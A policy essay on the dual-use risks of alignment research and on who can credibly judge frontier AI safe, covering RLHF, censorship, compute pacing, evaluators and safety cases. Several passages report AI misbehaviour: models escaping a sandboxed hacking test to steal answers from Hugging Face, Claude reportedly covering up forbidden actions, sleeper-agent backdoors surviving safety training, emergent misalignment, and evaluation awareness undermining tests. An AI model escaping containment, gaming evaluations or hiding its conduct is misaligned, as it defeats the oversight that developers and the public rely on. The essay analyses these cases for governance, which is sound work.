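The university team knew that its finding was dangerous, because a cheap way to find weaknesses in a model is most of what an attacker needs. The dangers of alignment research are rarely so clear in advance. A licensor, a treaty body, a funder or a laboratory's own managers would have to decide which projects can go ahead and which need a closer look, usually before anyone has seen the results. Whether they can do this depends on how the research would cause harm.

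### Speeding up AI development

The best-known dispute is about RLHF, the training method behind InstructGPT. Alignment researchers worked on it to get complicated human preferences into a machine. OpenAI then used it to build ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Some people in the alignment field complained that safety research had helped start a commercial race. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* calls RLHF the "poster child" for alignment work that people outside the field also want to use.

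Defenders answered that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, that progress depends heavily on computing power, and that companies would soon have found another way to make chatbots useful. The essay partly agrees, because people mostly use RLHF for its intended purpose, and a method clever enough to make a dangerous system practical should also work in a safe one. But it rejects the idea that one researcher's contribution is too small to matter. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, had only about 50 papers in 2022 on robustness (keeping a system reliable when it meets unusual inputs), so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that work. On the kind of robustness relevant to superintelligence, the essay estimates roughly that a researcher has only about ten effective competitors. Both figures are rough. Still, alignment researchers choose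 topics that they expect to matter for very capable AI, so their work may have larger side effects than one would expect from such a small group.

Later evidence on whether RLHF makes models more capable is mixed. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI compared the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. The average score rose only from 73.7 to 74.0 per cent, so RLHF added almost nothing to the model's ability on those exams. But reinforcement learning is now used for much more than improving a chatbot's behaviour. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Much of this newer training rewards correct answers instead of answers that people like, so RLHF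 is only partly responsible for its effects. The largest effect of RLHF may have been the investment that followed ChatGPT, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

A reviewer who wanted to avoid a repeat would have several things to look for. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe four ways in which alignment work can advance capabilities more than safeguards:

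- Better-behaved models are more useful tools for building the next ones.
- A safety project can produce an insight about capabilities.
- Someone can deliberately use money or staff meant for alignment to increase capabilities.
- Success can make more people want to build advanced AI.

A funder can check how a team spends its money. The other effects depend on what people do with the results, which even the team may not foresee. Guest and colleagues advise public funders to favour work that greatly reduces large risks relative to how much usefulness it adds, partly because companies already have reason to pay for usefulness.

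According to the essay on dual use, research that unlocks entirely new abilities is more worrying than research that makes existing products 5 per cent better. For example, an alignment researcher may need robustness research as one part of a larger plan, but somebody else can use the result to make a system work in new settings and ignore the rest of the plan.

Even public speculation about how AI might advance can contribute to harm, because it may give capability researchers new ideas. Safety researchers who speculate this way often assume that capability researchers have already thought of everything they could say. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, argues that this is wrong for complex questions with many connections to other fields, where there are always more lines of thought to follow. The essay offers no remedy, and it is hard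 to think of one that wouldn't also stop safety researchers from learning what is coming.

### Obedience to the wrong owner

Alignment research can also do harm through what Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem". A principal is the person or organisation whose intentions an AI system follows. If the principal is a criminal or a dictator, making the system more reliably obedient makes things worse.

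An early version of GPT-4 gives some idea of what unlimited obedience looks like. OpenAI had trained it with RLHF to be as helpful as possible but had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI who wanted to slow progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI never planned to release that version. It used another round of RLHF to make the model more harmless, so a reviewer who looked only at the method would have seen the same technique both times.

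For this reason, Guest and colleagues mostly propose limits on who has powerful systems. Governments would keep malicious groups away from large computing clusters, and developers would limit open release of the most powerful models. Neither measure requires anyone to decide which alignment papers are dangerous.

Alignment research can do harm even if a model's owner isn't malicious. Suppose a company would earn $10 million from releasing a model, and an accident would cost $1 billion, of which the company would have to pay $100 million. If the chance of an accident is 20 per cent, the company's expected payout is $20 million, more than it would earn, so it doesn't release the model. Alignment work then cuts the chance to 5 per cent. The expected payout falls to $5 million, so the company releases the model. But the expected total damage is $50 million, and if the model's total benefits are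 worth $30 million, society is $20 million worse off than before the alignment work. The release is worthwhile for society only if the chance of an accident falls below 3 per cent.

Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. In the example, the research was sound and the model became safer. The mistake was releasing it, so a power to block releases would address the problem better than a restriction on the research. The same is true when a partial success makes people feel safe enough to drop precautions they still need.

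### Tools for censorship

Alignment methods make a model more likely to give some answers and less likely to give others, whoever chooses the answers. Ball and Hackemann (2026) therefore argue in *Position*, a paper for that year's ICML, that alignment researchers are improving the tools of censors. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision. They match the main alignment methods to cases of each kind of misuse.

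| Method | What a censor needs | A reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the data before initial training | Control of the whole training process, and a great deal of computing power | Chinese companies remove "problematic" information and compile lists of forbidden keywords |
| Training the model's preferences afterwards | The model's weights, and moderate to high computing power | China's internet regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
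| Controlling the model while it runs | Access to the running system, and often very little computing power | The Chinese model Yi-large finished an answer critical of Xi Jinping, then replaced it with a refusal |

Filtering training data has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat a fact it never learned unless somebody supplies it later. Filtering can also spread without an order from a censor. Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because the Chinese government has so much influence over the text available for training in that language.

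Controls on a running model are shallower but easier to change. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon shifted. This was apparently due to changes in its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. Some of these changes also led Grok to praise Hitler.

These cases are good evidence that governments and owners use alignment methods to control what people read, but weaker evidence that alignment research made much difference, because keyword lists are older than language models and anyone who runs a chatbot can rewrite its hidden instructions. The argument is more convincing for research that makes refusals precise. A government that wants a popular chatbot to avoid discussing one massacre but remain useful on everything else benefits from the same advances as a company that wants its chatbot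 to refuse to explain bomb-making but still teach chemistry.

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that a government can ban foreign models, as China has done. That's true, but people notice a banned chatbot more easily than a fact that a chatbot leaves out. Another objection is that laws and courts protect the public, at least in democracies. In the United States, though, constitutional protection of free speech might also protect a company that manipulates its own model.

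Some libertarians go further and would stop all alignment research. They see jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as protection against censorship. Ball and Hackemann disagree, because criminals would benefit from unprotected models and alignment will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. They want outside audits of how companies align their models, tests for censorship that work without the company's help, and enough competing models to give users a choice.

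They also ask researchers to think harder about misuse before they publish, but past attempts have gone badly. An analysis of the impact statements researchers wrote in 2020 for NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, found that most were superficial and focused on benefits. ICML's guidelines let authors use a stock sentence when the ethical issues are well established. Researchers would probably submit many similar sentences to a permission system that relied on them to declare the dangers of their own work.

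### Building models that misbehave

Researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study it. They call such a model a model organism, after the mice and flies biologists use to study disease. This work doesn't make any AI system safer by itself, but it can show developers which safeguards fail.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training on prompts meant to provoke the behaviour could even teach a model to hide it better. Developers could learn from this that a model can pass its safety training and still be dangerous, but anyone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty could also learn that one might survive such training.

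A reviewer can probably recognise research that deliberately gives a model a bad trait, because the team says that is what it is doing, as does a biologist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to study it. But the purpose doesn't determine how dangerous the work is. Training a model to deceive is unlikely to hurt anyone if the model can barely program, but would be far riskier with a frontier model that has access to a company's computers. A reviewer would need to ask which model the team plans to alter, what systems it can access, and who will get the weights.

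Some models also misbehave unexpectedly. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A reviewer told only that the team planned to train a model on flawed code would have had little reason to expect this.

### When a safety test causes the harm

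When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, it didn't know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet released these models and was testing their ability to hack.

Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* how a test turned into an attack. Researchers at four universities and institutes had built an exercise called ExploitGym from 898 real flaws in widely used software. It measures whether a model can turn a reported flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the exercise with the model's safeguards switched off. Instead of solving the exercise, the model left its closed test environment to steal the answers from Hugging Face.

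*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, a longer analysis that OpenAI published in August 2026, discusses unauthorised communication, tampering with infrastructure, difficult tasks that gave the models no safe exit, and the coverage of safeguards in internal tests. These are problems with the design of the test and the models' conduct. A test of an ordinary skill could have caused the same damage if the models had been as capable and as poorly contained.

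The incident is the clearest case of immediate harm from safety work, and a system that sorted research by its purpose would probably have approved the test. Testing for dangerous abilities is a central part of most licensing proposals. Switching off safeguards also makes sense, because a developer needs to know what a model could do for someone who got past them. Yet several warning signs were visible before the test began: the model was unreleased, was good at hacking, and had no safeguards. OpenAI evidently didn't know that the test environment would fail to contain the model.

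Other developers have had similar trouble. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AIs have attacked real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His team at Anthropic has helped investigate several such cases, including one in cyber testing that involved Britain's AI Security Institute.

### Counting "capabilities activities"

A company that agreed to slow down could call its capability research "safety research" and continue it. *reflections on pausecon 2026*, an online discussion of a conference for people who want to pause AI, includes the complaint that much technical safety work is "capabilities masquerading as safety". Another participant rejects this as an excuse for undermining alignment work. Any limit on capability research needs a way to settle such disputes.

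The most direct attempt is a definition in Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (November 2026). They want laws or voluntary commitments to limit the computing power that AI companies use to make AI more capable, and they set three tests for a definition. First, cutting the computing power used for "capabilities activities" must slow AI progress substantially. Second, this must remain true when companies change or rename their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply the definition, even if they disagree about how much a given activity contributes to AI progress.

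A very simple definition, which counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work, passes all three. Westover and Sheffield exclude some work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", for two reasons. Companies could then use their remaining computing power to improve safety, and outside access to models spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If inspectors found either exclusion too hard to judge, the rule could drop it and count that work as capabilities.

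Westover and Sheffield think the definition can't identify what will improve AI, because the boundaries are too fuzzy. They would therefore rather count a harmless project as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI. This preference is also the main protection against relabelling, since a company gains nothing by renaming a project unless it can make the project fit a narrow exclusion. How work that uses little computing power is classified hardly matters to them, because it would barely change the total.

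Unlike a permit, this would let a company do any particular project that counted as capability research, as long as the total stayed under the limit. But if a safety team's work were wrongly counted towards the limit, the team would have to compete for computing power with teams building the next product, and the company's managers would decide who got it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition and explains how to enforce it. The definition covers any computing power with a positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Companies would log what every chip was doing, for whom, and with which model and data. People and AI systems would classify the work, the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64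 per cent of computing power goes to capability research and 4 per cent to other research. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

The published report would describe perhaps 30 supposedly non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the computing power they use. Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of that computing power. The chance that at least one mislabelled project turns up in 30 independent draws is

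1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>,

or about 96 per cent. If the company has mislabelled only a fiftieth, the chance is about 45 per cent. Random checks therefore work well against large-scale cheating, provided that the auditor recognises a mislabelled project on seeing it. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have so much reason to cheat. They argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

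### Five projects under the definition

The table applies the approach of Westover and Sheffield to five projects. The labels are judgements, because a project's details could change the answer.

| Project | Probable label | What the label misses |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor that reads a model's activations for signs of hidden misbehaviour | Narrow safety | A censor could use a similar monitor to detect forbidden opinions |
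| A new training method that makes a model more honest | Capabilities | A small trial could change the field while barely affecting the total |
| A small model trained to deceive | Narrow safety, and too small to matter | Someone could use the published method on a stronger model |
| A hacking test of an unreleased frontier model | Narrow safety | The model could escape from the test |
| An AI agent that does alignment research | Capabilities | The limit could hold back useful safety work |

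The monitor is easier to classify than interpretability as a whole. Lindsey reports that his team has shifted from trying to fully understand neural networks to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Monitors matter more now because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so a person who reads only the text may miss something. The team also studies how models generalise from their training. That research could help predict when training will make a model misbehave, but it could also help train a more capable model. An auditor might therefore have to divide one team's work between the two labels.

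Measuring computing power could miss the effect of the honesty method, which, like the training behind InstructGPT, could make a model far more useful while adding little to the total computing power used. Westover and Sheffield can accept this weakness in a limit on overall progress, which depends mostly on large experiments, but a gatekeeper who wanted to control particular discoveries could not.

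The preference for false positives probably means counting the alignment agent against the limit, because it could also do capability research and would use a lot of computing power. A company might argue that it had restricted the agent to safety, but an auditor would then have to check what the agent learned and whether anyone used its results elsewhere. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* gives another reason for caution. It forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because success is easier to measure and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is based on about a week's thought and a very uncertain model. The paper recommends building tools for automating safety research now and giving safety researchers better access, which is almost the opposite of counting their agents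 against a limit.

A limit on results would avoid much of this sorting. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so a lower loss generally means a more capable model. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's figures, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT and the GPT-3 model it came from would therefore have had the same score, and a company could make a model much better at writing code without approaching the limit.

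### What happens if safety work also advances capability

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model of a single AI laboratory to work out how much the difficulty of sorting research could matter to a regulator. The results follow from assumptions about the future and are not observations of any real company.

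At full speed, the imaginary laboratory gives 50 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. In 18 months it goes from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. The main scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way. A regulator tries to reduce this chance without taking too much from customers or delaying any ability by more than 12 months.

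Capability grows at the rate

φ(F)(xK)<sup>ε</sup>,

where K is the laboratory's total computing power, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) reflects the help that AI of capability F gives to the research. Gan sets ε at one half, so halving the share cuts the speed of progress to about 71 per cent of what it was. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later stage less dangerous, which is a reason to do more of it early.

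The regulator could divert computing power from customers to safety research early on, taking up to 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during this period. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance started at 25 per cent, it would fall to 14. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well would improve the result by less than one percentage point.

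Whether the computing power should come only from customers depends on the share they would have once capability research ended. If that share would be less than 63.5 per cent, the regulator does better to take some from capability research too. The choice also depends on how the laboratory divides its computing power at the start. According to one real company's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that capability research is the better source when research has a share that high.

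All these results assume that safety and capability research are separate. Gan finds that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, unless safety research also advances capability. If it does, the cost of each rule and the set of rules the regulator can afford both change.

Suppose every two units of computing power used for safety research also do the work of one unit in capability research. If the regulator raises the safety share from 5 to 20 per cent by taking computing power from customers, the formula implies that capability research speeds up by about 7 per cent, even though its official share is still 50 per cent. Dangerous abilities then arrive sooner, leaving less time to gain safety knowledge. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it surely differs between research on a monitor and research on a new training method.

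### What a reviewer can tell beforehand

A reviewer can judge how risky research is in advance when the danger comes from something that already exists. Before a hacking test, the reviewer can check how capable the model is, whether its safeguards are on, and what it could reach if it escaped. The same questions apply to a model trained to deceive. These projects are among the easier ones to judge, even though they sound alarming, and the sensible response is usually to require better containment. Small studies of older public models can mostly go ahead without review, unless the team plans to publish a working attack.

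Reviewers can't reliably tell whether new training methods, basic research on how models learn, or agents that automate research will do more good than harm, because that depends on discoveries and decisions that other people haven't yet made. Better-qualified reviewers would make fewer mistakes, but even an expert could hardly have foreseen ChatGPT from the early work on RLHF. Reviewers can treat all such work as capability research and accept that this will slow some alignment research. Or they can let small experiments begin and review them again before the team publishes, uses far more computing power, or puts the method into a product. The second approach lets reviewers see some results before they decide, but by then the researchers know the method and may be able to repeat it elsewhere.

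Reviewing research is least effective against censorship and misuse by a model's owners. The same method can train a model to refuse to help make nerve gas or to refuse to discuss a massacre, so reviewers can't tell from the method how it will be used. A government that reviews such methods may also be the one that wants to misuse them. Outsiders have a better chance of catching this misuse by testing the finished model.

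## Who is able to judge that AI work is safe?

Testing a finished model from outside helps only if the testers would notice a problem, could report it without suffering for it, and could get somebody to act on it. Anyone who judges AI work similarly needs competence, independence and authority. A competent judge can recognise safe work as well as find the danger in unsafe work. An independent judge loses nothing by giving an unwelcome verdict. A judge has authority if people accept its decisions, including those they dislike.

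It is hard to pass all three, partly because the best place to learn how frontier models misbehave is inside a company that sells them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report on California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that one of Ziosi's twelve co-authors now works for Anthropic and another for the state office that receives companies' reports under the law. A member of the advisory group has since joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean that a judge may one day want a job with the company under review.

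### Five kinds of judge

Company staff know the most, and they sometimes stop expensive work without being ordered to by outsiders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller ones had produced more evidence of alignment. But OpenAI acted only after its models had attacked another company, and employees who own shares in the company they work for can't give the public an independent opinion.

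Government evaluators have the best claim to authority, as long as people believe that politicians don't dictate their conclusions. But they have a harder time hiring competent people, because AI companies pay far more than governments do.

Intelligence agencies know a lot about what attackers want and can do, but a model that is good at hacking is useful to them too. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approved a random-number generator that the National Security Agency had promoted. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the agency had built a secret weakness into it, and the institute dropped it the next year. An agency could advise on threats without having the final say, which would also mean the public didn't have to accept verdicts whose reasons are secret.

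Private auditors can hire specialists, but the company being audited usually chooses the auditor. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. One of OpenAI's new assessors, the interpretability company Goodfire, illustrates the need for independence. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

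Academic referees don't work for the authors they judge, but they are inconsistent. In 2021 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 882 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 23 per cent of them, and each rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Referees also see only the paper, months after the work, and mostly ask whether a result is sound and new. They are useful for checking the methods behind a safety test, but much less useful for deciding whether a training run should start next week.

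### The evaluators of late 2026

The US government's evaluators work at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described it in November as "tiny" and said it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that a White House office had asked the division's officials to report to it informally, although the division is supposed to be independent.

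CAISSI still produces some tests through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test that Scale AI published in October to help agencies judge the risk of using models in chemistry. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the center more secure, but the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Department far more work. The department can't keep a leader in this small testing office, so it isn't ready to approve every frontier model.

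Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) seems more competent. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and has helped to develop safety cases for AI since 2024. Its weakness is that it depends on agreements with the companies for access to their models. If OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their new models, as Kelly reported, its expertise will be of little use on the models that matter most.

METR has better access than either, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic can require them to leave sensitive information out of what they publish.

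METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but can't check whether it supports the conclusions. METR itself found much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

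Others doubt that METR is independent at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of them. It refuses cash from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges argues could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can also end its arrangement with METR at any time.

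Gyges is right about Anthropic's power over its evaluators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Anthropic's own standard for independence excludes evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, and METR's free model use and borrowed equipment fit poorly with that standard. These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but they don't show that METR's verdicts are wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed.

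OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce, another evaluation group. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be left out but not object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

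### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. According to Brookings, its main requirements for the largest developers are safety frameworks, incident reports, internal governance and whistleblower protection. No official has to approve a model before its release. The developers design their own safeguards, publish the evidence for them, and can face penalties if they break their commitments.

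Ziosi and her co-authors call this approach "trust but verify" and regard it as a first step. In their view, lawmakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed, so the law is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. They want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

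California's SB 53 is weak on verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law gave the state no systematic way to check compliance, and left enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Every quarter, developers must send the state's emergency services office a summary of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse them and share what they learn.

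In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that may help. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, while AB 1405 sets standards for auditors and creates a state register of them. But the register need not open until 1 January 2029, when unregistered people will be barred from carrying out the audits it covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software trade association opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. The objection is fair, because it is hard to accredit auditors before anyone agrees on what they should know.

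### How a safety case is made and reviewed

A developer starts a safety case with a specific claim, for example that staff can use a new model inside the company without the model secretly sabotaging their work. The developer then lists the ways the claim could be false, divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support, and explains why each piece of evidence supports its claim. The explanation is essential because a model that can hack may still score low on a hacking test if the testers don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities.

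Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Other dangerous industries adopted them, and in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues suggested that AI companies and their regulators could use them too.

For a model that might covertly work against its developer, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that the developer must be able to support:

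- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Strong tests found no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried it during use inside the company.
- The developer would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

A reviewer looks for flaws in each step of the safety argument. For example, clean records of internal use prove little if the monitors covered only some of the company's computers. Good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence if the model could tell it was being tested, a problem Apollo Research calls evaluation awareness.

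METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how outside review works in practice. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff read the full draft as well as the public one, then asked for more private evidence in writing and in conversation. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get reliable answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

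METR judged that the evidence did not establish the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion anyway. By then METR had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. The review was useful, although Opus 4.6 was already on sale. METR caught an arithmetic mistake and noticed that an argument was missing about research that speeds up before it is fully automated.

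The next review was also late. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers learned this almost four months later. A licensor would have to make this kind of judgement before the model went into use, with less evidence and while the company waited for an answer.

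### Westover's case against relying on safety cases

Some people want to pace AI by making each deployment depend on a safety case. If outside auditors found the safety case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it addressed their concerns. Westover argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (30 November 2026) that this would fail even with well-meaning auditors.

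His central claim is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. It is much easier to argue that a weak model is harmless. One of AISI's templates, for example, is for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks. Once a model can, the developer must show instead that it won't, or that the safeguards will hold. Evaluation awareness undermines the tests that would normally support either claim.

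Without an accepted method, auditors would rely on judgements that others could reasonably dispute. Companies would press them to approve models, and auditors would rarely have clear proof of danger to justify refusing. Westover therefore expects dangerous models to still get through, but with "a stamp of approval". Vague standards would also let an auditor favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

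He has a second objection, which would hold even if the auditors could correctly identify every harmful deployment. Thieves could steal a company's methods or an unreleased model and use them without the company's safeguards. A rule that applies only when danger is close may also leave too little time to stop or to negotiate with other countries. And it would discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

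A safety review can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the accident, found that the engineers had missed serious design flaws because almost everyone involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety".

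### The defence, and limits that need less judgement

Feakins and colleagues nevertheless defend safety cases and blame the way AI researchers have used them. Too many AI safety cases, they argue, start with a finished model and conclude that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and a test flight that doesn't crash is only part of the evidence. A proper case would begin before training, influence how the developer builds the model, and continue until the model is retired. This answers much of Westover's complaint that review comes too late. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs are a move in that direction, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation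 or nuclear power.

Another advantage of safety cases is that they put the burden of proof on the company. If nobody can make a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, an honest reviewer must refuse it, and the company must wait until somebody can. Westover's argument therefore depends on his prediction that reviewers will give in. That is plausible, given who pays them and grants them access today, but legislators could give in to the same pressure and raise a fixed limit. Everyone would see legislators do that, whereas a weak argument can go unnoticed in a long technical document.

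Westover wants simple limits first, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment. One would bar companies from using any model made in the past six months for AI research, and another would bar models made after January 2026. A third would cut the computing power spent on AI research to zero, or to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. If the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of that computing power, as in Gan's model, cutting it to a tenth would leave progress at about 32 per cent of its original speed.

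An inspector can check a date or a log of computing power without deciding whether a model is trustworthy. Someone still has to decide when a model that is always in training was "made", which work counts as AI research, and where to set the limit. But a legislature can set the limit once, in public, instead of leaving auditors to make a harder judgement about every model. The drawback is that a simple limit holds back safe work as well as dangerous work.

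Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice, and fears that policymakers will adopt a flawed version unless someone works out a better one. Amodei would combine risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. That seems the better plan for now, provided that a favourable assessment can't cancel the limits. Fixed limits can hold while the reviewers are still learning, and their reviews will provide evidence for changing the limits later.

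### An invented example of screening

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 research proposals, of which 10 are dangerous. The reviewer blocks 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, and no real reviewer's error rates are known.

| | Blocked | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

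Only 9 of the 108 blocked proposals, about 8 per cent, are dangerous. Most of the refusals are mistakes, even though the reviewer rarely blocks a safe proposal, because safe proposals are so much more common than dangerous ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Compared with approving everything, the reviewer stops 9 dangerous projects but also blocks 99 safe ones, so review is better if letting through a dangerous project does more than 11 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Compared with banning everything, the reviewer allows 891 safe projects and one dangerous one, so a ban is better only if the dangerous project does more than 891 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. Someone who fears extinction may well think it does, at least for frontier models. For small experiments on old models, the ratio is probably below 11, and it would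 be better not to review them.

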